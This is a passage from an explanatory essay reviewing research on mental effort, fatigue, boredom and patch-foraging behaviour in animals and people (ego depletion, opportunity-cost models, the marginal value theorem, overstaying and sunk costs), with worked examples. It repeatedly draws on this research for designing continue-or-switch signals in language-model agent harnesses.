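Carter and McCullough then used the relation between study size and results to estimate what an infinitely large study would find. One version of the method gave an effect of 0.25, and another gave 0.10, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Hagger's group, which had done the original meta-analysis, objected in *It is premature to regard the ego-depletion effect as "Too Incredible"* (2014). Carter and colleagues published a larger analysis in 2015 that included unpublished work, and The Psychologist reported that they advised considering other theories of why self-control fails.

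Large replications have since given better evidence than any reanalysis of the old studies could. In 2016, Hagger and colleagues published a test that 23 laboratories ran using a common plan, with 2,141 participants, and found an effect size of 0.04. Vohs and colleagues published another in 2021, with 3,531 participants at 36 laboratories, and found an effect size of 0.06. Neither effect differed significantly from zero. Self-control may still weaken after longer or harder work than these experiments required, but the standard laboratory effect is close to zero.

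Researchers have also struggled to find a physical resource that mental effort uses up. Glucose was the favourite candidate. Agrawal, Mattar and colleagues (2021), in *The Temporal Dynamics of Opportunity Costs*, note that vision makes some of the brain's largest demands on glucose, so if using up glucose caused fatigue, recognizing a face should be more tiring than multi-digit arithmetic. More recently, Wiehler and colleagues proposed that demanding mental work causes glutamate, a signalling chemical, to build up outside brain cells, and that the brain then has to clear it. Holton and Holton consider this more promising, but they report that the build-up was related to people's willingness to take on demanding tasks and not to how effortful the tasks felt.

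The failure of the depletion experiments doesn't confirm the opportunity-cost model. Kurzban and colleagues offered their model partly as a better explanation of the depletion effect, and explaining an effect that may not exist doesn't support a theory. The depletion and opportunity-cost theories are also compatible in principle. *An Integrative Model of Effortful Control* combines energy costs, opportunity costs and processing limits with the gradual weakening of overworked processing units.

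### Objections to the model

Thirty commentaries accompanied the 2013 article. Kurzban and colleagues replied to them in *Cost-benefit models as the next, best option for understanding subjective effort* and, as its title indicates, continued to favour a cost-benefit explanation.

Carter and McCullough thought the opportunity-cost model was better than its rivals if depletion was real, but wanted researchers to establish first that it was. Their objection weakens the model less than it might seem to, because people plainly find some mental tasks effortful while doing them, and the model can explain that feeling even if performance on a later task never suffers.

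Wouter Kool and Matthew Botvinick raised a deeper objection in *The intrinsic cost of cognitive control* (2013). They agreed that motivation explains more than resources do, but argued that using executive functions is unpleasant in itself, whatever else a person could be doing. Telling the two views apart requires changing the alternatives while keeping the task the same. If effort is an opportunity cost, the task should feel less effortful when the alternatives get worse. The opportunity-cost model can explain why effort never disappears, because daydreaming is always available, but this makes the model harder to refute. For an AI agent, the price of a token is an intrinsic cost, and the agent's budget may add an opportunity cost if other tasks need the same tokens.

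Bruyneel and Dewitte argued that weighing costs and benefits itself requires executive functions and can therefore go wrong when those functions are busy. A person deep in a difficult problem may be unable to judge well whether it is worth continuing. This objection can be answered if the comparison is quick and approximate, and Székely and Michael (2020), in *The Sense of Effort*, later proposed that the brain uses heuristics for it. But the objection is serious for language models, because a model that has misdiagnosed a bug is likely to rely on the same misdiagnosis when it estimates how close it is to a fix. This is a reason to have the harness, or a second model without access to the first one's reasoning, judge whether to continue.

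More recently, Holton and Holton raised two objections. In the first, someone starts a difficult book instead of watching television and finds it a struggle. Half an hour later the book is gripping and the effort has gone, although television is as good as ever. So effort must depend on how the value of the alternative compares with the value of the current task, not on the value of the alternative alone. The second objection is that this comparison doesn't fully explain effort either. A cyclist riding up a steep hill to a party learns that Beyoncé is there. The party is now vastly better than anything else the cyclist could do, yet the hill still takes effort.

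The hill example is mainly a problem for a single theory of mental and physical effort, whereas Kurzban and colleagues were explaining mental effort. The other objection applies to mental effort too. A couple having a heated argument may know that it is pointless and that they could spend the evening better, but carrying on feels easy and stopping takes effort. In such cases, people know the opportunity cost but don't feel it. An agent with a signal modelled on human effort might also fail to register some opportunity costs, so a designer would need to test whether the signal responds to every important one.

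### How fast to act

Opportunity cost also affects how quickly an animal should work. Niv, Daw and colleagues (2006), in *Tonic dopamine*, modelled a rat in a chamber with a lever that releases food. The rat chooses what to do next and how long to spend on it. Acting slowly is less tiring but delays everything that comes afterwards.

Let $d$ be the time the rat takes over an action. The effort cost is $C/d$, where $C$ is a constant that is larger for harder actions, so doing the action in half the time costs twice as much effort. While the rat is busy it also forgoes the average reward it could have earned, which is $R$ per second. The total cost is

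$$K(d) = \frac{C}{d} + Rd$$

The cost is lowest where its derivative is zero:

$$-\frac{C}{d^2} + R = 0$$

Solving for $d$ gives the best delay:

$$d^* = \sqrt{\frac{C}{R}}$$

The second derivative, $2C/d^3$, is positive, so this is a minimum. At the best delay, the cost of effort equals the cost of lost reward.

Suppose $C$ is 8. In a poor environment the average reward is 0.5 points a second, and in a rich one it is 2.

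| Delay | Total cost, poor environment | Total cost, rich environment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 8 + 0.5 = 8.5 | 8 + 2 = 10 |
| 2 seconds | 4 + 1 = 5 | 4 + 4 = 8 |
| 4 seconds | 2 + 2 = 4 | 2 + 8 = 10 |
| 8 seconds | 1 + 4 = 5 | 1 + 16 = 17 |

The rat should take four seconds in the poor environment and two in the rich one, where rewards are four times as high. Niv and colleagues describe the best delay as inversely proportional to the average reward rate, but with an effort cost of $C/d$ it is inversely proportional to the square root of that rate.

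The average reward rate is the opportunity cost of the rat's time, whatever the rat is doing, including actions that bring no food. Hunger makes food more valuable and so raises this cost. If hunger tripled the average reward rate, the rat should take about 42% less time over each action, even grooming, because it can get back to the lever sooner. Niv and colleagues use this to explain why hungry rats do everything faster.

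They also suggest that the brain represents the average reward rate through the steady background level of dopamine, a chemical involved in movement and motivation. *Dopamine Manipulation Affects Response Vigor Independently of Opportunity Cost* (2016), a later experiment with healthy people, reports in its title a finding that counts against this. The derivation doesn't depend on which chemical, if any, carries the signal.

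In the marginal value theorem, the same average rate determines when a forager should leave a patch. A forager in a richer environment should therefore work faster and move on sooner. A developer who can pay extra for faster model output faces a choice like the rat's, and the extra speed is worth more when other tasks are waiting. If a run has only one task and nobody needs the answer before morning, $R$ is close to zero and the slower, cheaper option is better.

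### Fatigue as the value of thinking

Agrawal and colleagues argue that a complete opportunity-cost theory has to specify what the alternative activity is and explain why the feeling changes over time. In their theory, fatigue reflects the value of stopping to think, and boredom reflects the value of exploring something else. Both activities give up some reward now in return for better decisions later.

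The thinking in question is replay. When a rat rests, cells in its hippocampus that normally fire when it is at particular places fire in sequence, as if the rat were running along a path. Replay can help the rat work out the consequences of what it already knows, just as a chess player who has learned the rules still has to think about which moves are good. But replay rarely happens while the rat is running, probably because the same cells can't represent two places at once, so it takes time that the rat could have spent getting food.

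The value $B$ of replaying one remembered step is the product of two quantities. One is the extra reward the animal would get each time it returned to that place, because it would now choose better there. The other is the expected number of future visits, with later visits counting for less. The net value of replay is then

$$N = \gamma^{\tau} B - (1 - \gamma^{\tau})\,V$$

where $V$ is the expected future reward if the animal acts at once, $\gamma$ is the factor by which a reward loses value for each step of delay, and $\tau$ is the time replay takes relative to a physical step. The animal should rest when $N$ is positive for at least one memory, and Agrawal and colleagues propose that it feels this as fatigue.

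In rats, replay runs about 25 times as fast as movement, so $\tau$ is about 0.04. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.95 and acting at once is worth 100 points. The delay from one replay then reduces that value by about 0.2 points. If the replay would improve the animal's choice by half a point on each of two future visits, $B$ is 1 and $N$ is about 0.8, so the animal should replay the memory before acting. Once it has learned most of what it can from that memory, $B$ might be only 0.1. Then $N$ is about −0.1 and the animal should act. If replay were as slow as movement, even the first replay would not be worthwhile, because the delay would lose 5 points and the replay would gain only 1.

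In this model, fatigue grows with time because the animal has to gather experience before it has anything to think through. A simulated agent searching for a reward on a grid didn't replay its experience at all during its first attempt, then replayed it extensively, and stopped once it had learned the grid well enough. It replayed less on an easier grid, which fits the observation that hard tasks are more tiring. According to the model, then, fatigue should eventually fall, and a task that someone has fully mastered shouldn't be mentally tiring however long it lasts. If such a task feels wearisome, the feeling would have to be boredom or have some other cause.

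For a language-model agent, the equivalent of rest might be to stop calling tools, reread its notes and work out why its last five attempts failed, without leaving the task. An agent that always switched tasks when progress was poor would sometimes leave when it already had the information it needed but hadn't yet put it together.

### Boredom as the value of exploring

Exploring can bring information that no amount of thinking would provide. Agrawal and colleagues add the value of this information to the reward an agent expects from an action on present knowledge. The exact value is usually too hard to calculate, so they give a common approximation called the upper confidence bound:

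$$\text{bonus}_i = \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln n}{n_i}}$$

Here $n$ is the total number of trials so far and $n_i$ is the number spent on option $i$. Each trial on an option lowers that option's bonus and slightly raises the bonus of every other option.

Suppose an agent has tried task B four times and now works only on task A, which it expects to yield one point more per trial. After 10 trials in total, the bonus is 0.88 for A and 1.07 for B, a difference far too small to make the agent try B again. After 53 trials, the bonuses are 0.40 and 1.41, a difference of just over one point, so the agent tries B. If B yields what the agent expected, that trial lowers B's bonus enough that the agent returns to A and doesn't try B again until it has completed 86 trials in total.

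On this account, boredom grows because the agent learns more about its current task while its knowledge of other tasks stays the same. Boredom can therefore grow even when the current task is as rewarding as ever and the marginal value theorem gives no reason to leave. Boredom also leads to brief visits to other tasks more often than to permanent departures. Agrawal and colleagues likewise describe agents that go back and forth between tasks.

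The formula doesn't account for how much of the agent's budget remains. Its bonus for a neglected option keeps growing for as long as the agent continues its current task, but information is only useful if the agent can act on it. An agent with one action left gains nothing by finding out whether another task would have been better. A signal based on this formula should therefore shrink as the budget runs down, unless the harness saves what the agent learns for later runs.

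### Boredom as a departure from the desired level of engagement

Danckert and Elpidorou (2023), in *In search of boredom*, disagree that boredom tracks alternatives. They argue that people try to keep their mental engagement within a desired range, and that boredom signals that they have drifted out of it. This requires a person to have some expectation of how engaging an activity should be, monitor how engaging it is, and compare the two. A detective novel on the beach may satisfy someone who hopes only to relax, but it will dissatisfy someone who wants to finish a draft that afternoon.

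Danckert and Elpidorou raise several objections to the opportunity-cost view. People have to do some tasks, such as filing tax returns, even when the opportunity cost is high. Effort and fatigue are also supposed to signal opportunity costs, but they don't feel like boredom. And people who are especially prone to boredom often do nothing about it, or turn to something no better.

The objection about the tax return is the weakest of these. A person can feel drawn to better activities and still do the return, much as a hungry person can wait for dinner. The objection about effort and fatigue is stronger, though Agrawal and colleagues offer a partial answer by assigning fatigue and boredom to different alternatives. Neither theory explains very well why boredom-prone people fail to act. Danckert and Elpidorou suggest that such people may have a narrow idea of what counts as engaging, or may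 judge value and progress poorly.

The two views have different implications for what should make someone more or less bored:

| Change | If boredom tracks opportunity cost | If boredom tracks desired engagement |
|---|---|---|
| A better alternative appears, but the task is as engaging as expected | More boredom | No change |
| The person expects a more engaging task, with the same alternatives | No change | More boredom |
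| The alternatives disappear, but the task is still dull | Less boredom | Little change |
| The task becomes too unpredictable to learn from | More boredom only if the task is now worth less than the alternatives | More boredom |

These predictions are hard to separate in practice, because seeing an attractive alternative can also change what a person expects. Danckert and Elpidorou use this to reinterpret an experiment in which people were more bored in a room with toys they weren't allowed to touch than in an empty one. The toys may have raised participants' hopes of being engaged. Danckert and Elpidorou suggest manipulating expectations directly.

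They also connect boredom to how fast a person's predictions are improving. A repetitive task soon becomes fully predictable, and a stream of random numbers never becomes predictable, so both become boring once there is nothing left to learn. A harness could compute a similar signal by comparing an agent's recent progress with the progress its developer expected. Unlike an opportunity cost, this comparison works when the agent has only one task and no information about any others. But it doesn't show whether switching tasks would be better, and if the developer expects too much progress, the signal will be high on every difficult task.

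### What a feeling could add to a calculation

Wojtowicz and Loewenstein point out that thinking about where to direct the mind uses the same capacity that one is trying to allocate. They describe boredom, curiosity, flow (complete absorption in an activity) and mental effort as states that help people direct attention without using much of it on the decision. Something like these feelings may therefore be useful even to an agent that can estimate its opportunity cost explicitly.

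Software can make the same saving. Suppose each of an agent's actions takes 1,000 tokens and a careful estimate of whether to continue takes 300. The agent would use 23% of its tokens on estimates if it made one before every action, but only 3% if it made one after every ten actions. A harness can count the actions since the last improvement with almost no computation, and trigger the careful estimate only when the count is high.

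Feelings also arise automatically. The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon proposed in 1967 that emotions pull attention away from a current goal when something more urgent comes up. The standard agent loop doesn't prompt an agent to calculate whether to switch tasks, so an agent absorbed in one bug may not think to do it. An automatic signal could interrupt that agent.

Wojtowicz and Loewenstein also compare feelings to prices. The price of a coffee summarizes the alternatives well enough that a shopper doesn't compare the coffee with everything else the money could buy. Hunger, shame and curiosity similarly let a person trade off very different goals. An agent with several tasks and a shared budget can use a shadow price to make such trade-offs, if someone can estimate it.

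Unpleasant feelings also motivate people, who can know it is time to stop and still carry on, to act on what they know. Software may not need this motivation. A harness can end the run or require the model to report to the user, so it needs only a signal of boredom, without a drive to act on it.

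## Foraging experiments with animals and people

Theories of effort and boredom are hard to test because researchers can't directly observe how much effort people feel or which alternatives they have in mind. Foraging experiments are easier to interpret because the researcher sets how fast a patch runs down and how long it takes to reach the next one, and can then calculate the best time to leave. Birds, monkeys, rats and people mostly adjust their leaving times in the direction the marginal value theorem predicts, but they often stay too long.

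The ecologist Richard Cowie ran an early test with six great tits and published it in 1977. He hid pieces of mealworm in cups of sawdust on artificial trees in an aviary. To make travel take longer without moving the trees, he gave the cups lids that were harder to remove. The birds then searched each cup for longer, roughly as the theorem predicted. The prediction was more accurate when Cowie also counted the energy the birds spent travelling and searching.

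Hayden, Pearson and Platt (2011) gave monkeys a similar choice on a screen. A monkey could look at one target for a sip of juice that shrank each time, or look at another and wait without juice for the first to return to its full value. The monkeys took more sips before leaving the first target when the wait was longer. The researchers also recorded neurons in the anterior cingulate cortex, a brain region involved in monitoring rewards. These neurons fired more strongly with each successive decision to stay, and the monkey left when the firing reached a certain level. Longer waits raised that level and slowed the build-up. The brain may therefore use something like a counter with an adjustable limit, although recordings alone can't show that the counter causes the animal to leave.

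Outside the laboratory, patches rarely have clear edges. Pacheco-Cobos and colleagues (2019) dealt with this by tracking the movements of Nahua mushroom gatherers in a Mexican forest. After a find, the gatherers searched nearby, slowly and with many turns. If they found nothing more, they resumed walking faster and straighter. These changes fitted the marginal value theorem, but the researchers couldn't alter the forest to see whether the gatherers would adjust.

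Wispinski, Butcher and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive patch foraging in deep reinforcement learning agents*, list further studies of rodents, birds, fish and bees that support the theorem, and note many cases of overstaying, also called overharvesting. Kane, Bornstein and colleagues (2019), in *Rats exhibit similar biases in foraging and intertemporal choice tasks*, report that most studies have found overstaying.

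### The orchard task

In *Learning the opportunity cost of time in a patch-foraging task* (2015), Constantino and Daw had people pick apples in a virtual orchard. At each tree, a person could pick again, usually for fewer apples than last time, or spend time travelling to a fresh tree. In two experiments, the researchers made some blocks of the session richer than others, which changed the opportunity cost of staying, and people adjusted when they left a tree.

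*Chronic and Acute Stress Promote Overexploitation in Serial Decision Making* (Lenow, Constantino and colleagues, 2017) used a nearly identical task with 65 people. Each person spent four seven-minute blocks in orchards where travel between trees took either 6 or 12 seconds. The first pick from a fresh tree gave about ten apples, and each further pick took 3 seconds and gave on average 88% as many as the one before. People knew that only the travel time differed between orchards, and they earned money for their apples.

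If every tree behaved exactly like the average one, a person would collect apples at these rates:

| Picks per tree | Apples per second, 6-second trips | Apples per second, 12-second trips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.67 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 2.09 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 2.22 | 1.59 |
| 6 | 2.13 | 1.65 |
| 8 | 1.98 | 1.62 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 1.54 |

The best plan is four picks per tree when trips are short and six when they are long. In the real task, trees varied at random, and Lenow and colleagues calculated that the optimal thresholds for leaving were 6.52 apples per pick with short trips and 5.31 with long ones.

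People's thresholds were about 1.2 apples lower in the orchards with long trips, which is almost exactly the optimal difference. But in both kinds of orchard, the thresholds were about one apple too low on average. At these rates of depletion, people picked one or two extra times per tree. Two extra picks would reduce the harvest by about 4% with short trips and 2% with long ones, so people had little to gain from correcting the error.

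To choose a threshold, people had to learn how good each orchard was. Constantino and Daw compared two models of this learning. In temporal-difference learning, the dominant model in neuroscience, a person learns a separate value for each choice in each situation, such as picking again from a tree that has just given seven apples. The other model, suggested by the marginal value theorem, needs only a running average of apples per second. *Disentangling the roles of dopamine and noradrenaline in the exploration-exploitation tradeoff*, a later study with the orchard task, gives an update rule for that average, which can be written as

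$$\rho_{\text{new}} = \rho + \left[1 - (1-\alpha)^{\tau}\right]\left(\frac{r}{\tau} - \rho\right)$$

Here $\rho$ is the current estimate, $r$ is the number of apples from the latest action, $\tau$ is the number of seconds it took, and $\alpha$ sets how fast the person learns. Longer actions change the estimate more.

Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.01 and someone's estimate is 2 apples a second. A 12-second trip that ends with ten apples brings in 0.83 a second, so the estimate falls to 1.87. The next pick yields 8.8 apples in 3 seconds and raises the estimate to 1.90. At that rate, 3 seconds would bring in 5.7 apples, so the person should leave once the next pick would probably yield less than that.

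The running average predicted people's trial-to-trial choices better than temporal-difference learning did. But one threshold works for every tree in the orchard, which suits a running average. Zalabak and colleagues (2026) point out that most patch-leaving experiments share this feature. Success in them therefore doesn't show that people can set a different threshold for each kind of task.

### Why foragers overstay

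Kane and colleagues tested several explanations of overstaying in rats. In their first experiment, eight rats pressed a lever for sugar water, and each press gave 8 microlitres less than the last. A rat could leave by poking its nose into a hole at the back of the chamber, and a fresh lever appeared 10 or 30 seconds later.

The rats stayed for about 3.5 more presses for every extra 30 microlitres in a patch's first reward, close to the optimal 3.75 under the theorem. They also stayed for 1.9 more presses when travel took 30 seconds. But on average they made 3.4 presses too many.

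A rat might overstay because it dislikes leaving, or because twice as much sugar water seems less than twice as good. It might also underestimate the pause after each reward, or value later rewards less. To distinguish these explanations, Kane and colleagues made two changes that kept the average reward per second the same. In one experiment they doubled all the rewards and delays, and in another they moved three seconds of waiting from after each reward to before it.

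| Explanation | Effect of doubling rewards and delays | Effect of moving part of the wait before the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Dislike of leaving | No extra overstaying | No change |
| Larger rewards seem proportionally less valuable | More overstaying | No change |
| Underestimating pauses after rewards | More overstaying | Earlier leaving |
| Discounting delayed rewards | More overstaying | Earlier leaving |
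| What the rats did | Stayed 1.9 presses longer | Left 2.3 presses earlier |

Only the last two explanations fit both results. Kane and colleagues then lengthened the pause after each reward from 3 to 12 seconds for another eight rats. These rats left 1.4 presses earlier, as they should have, and didn't overstay significantly more than with the short pause. This is evidence against underestimation, but it doesn't clearly support discounting, because Kane and colleagues had expected discounting to increase overstaying here too.

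The better evidence for discounting comes from their comparison of ten models across all five foraging experiments. The best one discounts future rewards at two different rates. The present value of a reward $r$ that arrives after $t$ seconds is

$$V = r\left[\omega e^{-\beta t} + (1-\omega)e^{-\delta t}\right]$$

where $\beta$ is the fast rate, $\delta$ is the slow rate and $\omega$ is the weight on the fast one. As an invented example, take equal weights and rates of 0.5 and 0.01 per second. A reward worth 100 immediately is then worth 60 if it comes in three seconds and 46 if it comes in ten. Because the value drops so steeply at first, the next sip can seem better than a much larger one after a trip. The same model also gave the best account of the second group's choices between smaller, earlier rewards and larger, later ones.

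Discounting is a less convincing explanation for people. A rat drinks its reward at once, but people in the orchard received their money after the session, regardless of when they had picked each apple. Lenow and colleagues also point out that researchers usually measure human impatience over days or weeks, and that such slow discounting would hardly affect choices that take 6 to 12 seconds.

Lenow and colleagues found that people who reported more stress over the past month overstayed more, as did those whose levels of cortisol, a stress hormone, rose more during the experiment. They suggest that stress makes the whole environment seem poorer, which would lower a person's estimate of the background rate. The evidence is mostly correlational. The researchers had asked 36 of the participants to hold an arm in ice water, but being in that group did not by itself predict when people left.

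Chance may also affect when foragers leave a patch. The theorem implies that a forager in the same situation should always leave at the same moment, but real foragers vary. Scholey, Apps and Humphries (2026), in *Stochastic choice drives variability in patch foraging decisions in humans and rats*, reanalysed two experiments with 39 and 29 people, along with the travel-time data from Kane's eight rats. They modelled each decision as partly random, with leaving more likely as the reward shrank, and this was enough to explain how much the foragers varied.

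A forager with unreliable timing can have a good reason to overstay, because leaving much too early is worse than leaving much too late. In the simplified orchard with short trips, leaving three picks early loses 25% of the apples, while leaving three picks late loses only 8%. A person who makes one, four or seven picks with equal probability would do better with two, five or eight, but only by 0.3%, and a second extra pick would make things worse.

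Harhen and Bornstein (2023) argue in *Overharvesting in human patch foraging reflects rational structure learning and adaptive planning* that overstaying can be a rational response to uncertainty. In their model, a forager has to infer from experience what kinds of patch exist. The less certain it is, the more it discounts future rewards, and so the longer it stays in its current patch. Participants in their patch-leaving task adapted to the environment in ways that fitted the model.

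This explanation is plausible for someone new to a task, but it implies that overstaying shrinks as the forager learns. Kane's rats had five days of training in each condition, and they still overstayed in an experiment where every patch was alike, so uncertainty about patch types is unlikely to be the main reason they overstayed.

Some foragers don't overstay. *Reward maximization assessed using a sequential patch depletion task* reports that a large sample of rats stayed too long when travel delays were short but left too early when they were long. In *Differential patch-leaving behavior during probabilistic foraging in humans and gerbils*, which covers 52 people and 18 gerbils, only the people overstayed, although the two species did different tasks. A fixed bias towards staying can't explain these differences. *Sex differences in patch-leaving foraging decisions in rats* suggests that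 overstaying has several causes and that rats may be pursuing more than food.

### Sunk costs in mice, rats and people

Foragers might also stay because of the time they have already spent waiting. In *Sensitivity to "sunk costs" in mice, rats, and humans*, Sweis and colleagues (2018) tested for this effect in 32 mice, 10 rats and 65 people. The rodents had a limited time each day to collect food from four sites with different flavors. At the entrance to each site, a tone indicated how long the wait would be, up to 30 seconds. An animal that went in heard the tone count down and could leave at any point. People did a similar task in which they waited for short videos to download.

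An animal that has just accepted a 10-second wait has as much waiting ahead of it as one that accepted 30 seconds and has waited for 20. If sunk costs don't matter, both should be equally likely to stay. But in all three species, those that had waited longer were more likely to stay. Time spent hesitating at the entrance had no such effect.

Ott and colleagues replied in *Apparent sunk cost effect in rational agents* (2022) that animals that ignore sunk costs could produce the same pattern. Suppose an animal is keen on the food on half of its visits and lukewarm on the other half. During every five seconds of waiting, it has a 5% chance of quitting if it is keen and a 30% chance if it is lukewarm, no matter how long it has waited. At the start of a 10-second wait, the average chance that it stays to the end is 70%. After 20 seconds of a 30-second wait, most of the lukewarm visits have ended,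 so the animal is keen on 77% of the visits that remain. The average chance that it stays for the last 10 seconds is then 81%, even though its past waiting doesn't affect its decisions.

Ott and colleagues showed that a simulated reward-maximizing agent could reproduce the published results through this kind of selection. *Competitive Integration of Time and Reward Explains Value-Sensitive Foraging Decisions* (Bukwich, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) provides independent evidence that an animal's willingness to wait varies over time. Its model could explain when mice left a patch by assuming that rewards and elapsed time have opposite effects on the decision to leave, and that the animal's patience drifts slowly.

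The reply shows that the original comparison can't establish that sunk costs influence animals, but it doesn't prove that animals ignore them. The finding about hesitation doesn't settle the question either, because an animal that hesitates for a long time isn't necessarily keen on the food. A better experiment would prevent the animal from leaving until a randomly chosen time had passed, then let it decide whether to stay. Animals would then be equally keen on the food, on average, after short and long waits, so any remaining effect of past waiting would be much stronger evidence that sunk costs matter.

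Developers could make the same mistake when reading the logs of software agents. If runs that reach step 100 usually finish, the agent may have abandoned most of the hard tasks earlier, rather than become more persistent after long effort.

### What a designer can borrow

A harness could easily keep the running average from the orchard task, measuring reward per token instead of per second. An agent would then stay longer on a task when setting up the next one took many tokens, and leave sooner when good tasks were plentiful, as animals and people do even when they overstay. The average is a good guide only if the next tasks resemble the previous ones.

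If the agent knows which tasks are waiting, it should use that information too. In *Control over patch encounters changes foraging behavior*, Hall-McMaster, Dayan and Schuck (2021) gave people a limited number of sites that refilled at different rates. When people could choose where to go next, they visited the faster-filling sites more often, left sites at higher reward levels, and earned more overall. Their decisions to leave depended on both the average reward rate and the rewards at the other sites.

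The experiments don't show how patient an agent should be on other kinds of task. Patches give rewards along the way, unlike a task such as the data migration described earlier. In the waiting task of Sweis and colleagues, the reward does come only at the end, but the animals knew from a tone exactly how long they had to wait, whereas an agent fixing a bug seldom knows how long the fix will take.

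Animals may also discount future rewards because of risks that software doesn't face. Kane and colleagues note that discounting makes sense when the environment may change before a reward arrives. Another bird may eat the berries on the next bush, but a question in an agent's queue will usually still be there in ten minutes. If users sometimes withdraw their questions, the harness can discount delayed answers by the actual risk of withdrawal. If that risk is 1% per minute, an answer that the agent can't deliver for ten minutes should be discounted by about 10%.

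## Experiments on whether effort and boredom follow the alternatives

Animals and people respond to the alternatives when they forage, but this doesn't show that effort or boredom guides them. Few experiments have directly tested whether the same task feels harder or duller when the alternatives improve. The best one found that boredom rises when there are more attractive things to do, but the evidence that effort and fatigue do the same is weaker.

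### Working faster when time is worth more

*The opportunity cost of time modulates cognitive effort* (Otto and Daw, 2019) tested whether people put less thought into a task when their time is worth more. In the first experiment, 32 people had 600 milliseconds to judge which of two squares contained more dots. Before each trial, they saw how many cents a right answer would earn. The offers drifted up and down during the 20-minute session, so each person's recent earnings per second also rose and fell. When earnings were high, any delay before the next trial cost more in lost earnings.

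People answered faster and made more mistakes when their average earnings were high. The regression estimates imply that when those earnings rose by one standard deviation, a typical answer came about 4 milliseconds sooner and accuracy fell from about 65% to 61%. The time saved was not worth the lost accuracy. Participants completed 220 trials on average, or one every 5.5 seconds, so answering 4 milliseconds sooner saved less than a thousandth of their time, while the extra mistakes cost them about 5% of their expected winnings. Otto and Daw suggest that the response may be a reflex rather than a calculation.

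In one of their other two experiments, 50 people pressed a left or right button according to a circle's color while ignoring which side of the screen it was on. In the other, 33 people switched between judging a square's color and its pattern. In both, higher average earnings again led to faster answers and more mistakes, even though slower answers in the switching task were no more accurate than fast ones. The size of these effects is uncertain because the article's text and tables give different estimates.

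Otto and Daw inferred effort from speed and accuracy, and didn't ask participants how hard the task felt. The alternative to each trial was another trial of the same task, so the experiments are about how fast to work rather than when to switch tasks.

The reward on offer for the current trial had no detectable effect on speed or accuracy in any of the three experiments, which doesn't fit the theory well. Under the theory, people should try harder for 90 cents than for 10 if average earnings are the same. This may be because changing one's level of effort from trial to trial is itself demanding. In *The Cost of Regulating Effort*, Kukkonen, Braem and colleagues (2025) found in four experiments that information about rewards and difficulty affected performance more when it applied further ahead.

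### Fatigue and the value of leisure

Dora, van Hooff and colleagues (2022), in *The effect of opportunity costs on mental fatigue in labor/leisure trade-offs*, had 430 participants across four experiments repeatedly rate their fatigue and choose between paid work and unpaid leisure. Bijleveld, in *Choices between labor and leisure in lab and life*, describes the work as a 2-back memory task, in which a person decides whether each item matches the one shown two places earlier. Leisure was something like playing with a smartphone.

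In every experiment, people were more likely to choose leisure when they felt more tired. But when the researchers made leisure more or less valuable relative to the work, they found no effect on fatigue. The prediction that fatigue depends on the value of the alternatives therefore failed its most direct test.

The failure counts less against the theory because the manipulation had no detectable effect on people's choices either. If participants had come to value leisure more, they should have chosen it more often. The changes may have been too small to matter to them. Dora and colleagues also found that people who said they valued the leisure task more became more tired while working and less tired during leisure. That fits the theory, but the analysis was exploratory, and someone who dislikes memory tasks might both tire quickly and rate the leisure task highly.

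Other researchers changed the value of the work instead. In *A multifaceted investigation of the link between mental fatigue and task disengagement* (2015), Hopstaken, van der Linden and colleagues had participants work for two hours. Their performance declined and their pupils, whose size tends to reflect mental engagement, shrank. When the researchers raised the rewards, both recovered. *The Effects of Mental Fatigue on Effort Allocation*, by Wang, Chang and colleagues, cites further studies in which money or other incentives reversed the signs of fatigue. These results suggest that tired people can still work but are less willing to. Almost any theory of motivation predicts that people try harder for larger rewards, however, so the results don't specifically support an opportunity-cost theory.

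Fatigue in a laboratory may also be a poor guide to fatigue at work. *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* (2025) examined how specialized nurses on Sweden's national medical advice line judged the urgency of calls. The work is difficult and repetitive, yet the study found no sign that fatigue affected the nurses' decisions. If they did feel tired, their judgments may have held up because a caller's health matters more to a nurse than a memory task does to a volunteer.

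### Boredom in a room full of things to do

The clearest support for the opportunity-cost view comes from an experiment that Danckert and Elpidorou later reinterpreted. In *Rich environments, dull experiences*, Struk, Scholer and colleagues (2020) asked 228 students to sit alone for 15 minutes and entertain themselves with their thoughts. Some sat in a nearly empty room. Others sat in a room with a laptop open at Google, an unfinished jigsaw puzzle, a half-built Lego car, and crayons with paper, but were told not to touch anything. A hidden camera recorded whether they obeyed.

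Among the 182 students who followed the rules, average boredom on a nine-point scale was 4.47 in the room with things to do and 3.62 in the empty room. The difference is 0.39 standard deviations, a fairly small effect. A quarter of the students in the room with things to do broke the rules, compared with about 15% in the empty one. Excluding them could have distorted the comparison, but the averages were almost the same with everyone included.

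If boredom pushes people towards alternatives, we would expect students in the fuller room to report a stronger wish to do something. The estimated difference was in that direction, at 0.24 standard deviations, but it wasn't significant. If that is the true effect, an experiment of this size would meet the researchers' threshold for significance only about one time in five, so this result is weak evidence either way.

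It is also unclear why the objects made students more bored. Students may have felt they were giving up more by sitting still, or, as Danckert and Elpidorou suggest, the objects may have raised their hopes of being engaged. Students also had to resist the objects, which would take effort according to Holton and Holton's theory, and they may have reported some of that strain as boredom.

Outside the laboratory, people can usually take up the activities around them, such as a puzzle. In *An empty room can actually be less boring* (2020), Struk told PsyPost that nobody had yet tested whether bringing a phone to a lecture makes the lecture more boring. Richer surroundings can relieve boredom when people are free to enjoy them. In a field experiment in *Nature Adds Color to Life*, people were less bored in natural surroundings than in artificial ones.

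A boredom signal for an AI agent could go wrong in the same way as the students' boredom may have, by rising whenever the agent can see attractive tasks, even ones it has no permission to start. A designer should leave those tasks out of the calculation because they aren't real alternatives.

### Choosing work over empty waiting

People sometimes choose effort over doing nothing, so a wish to avoid effort can't fully explain their choices. Wu and colleagues reported in 2023 that people preferred easy arithmetic to hard arithmetic, but preferred hard arithmetic to doing nothing. Embrey, Mason and Newell (2024), in *Too hard, too easy, or just right?*, gave every participant all three comparisons between an easy task, a hard task and doing nothing. Their analysis covered 49 students who took part online and 51 who came to a laboratory and handed over their phones.

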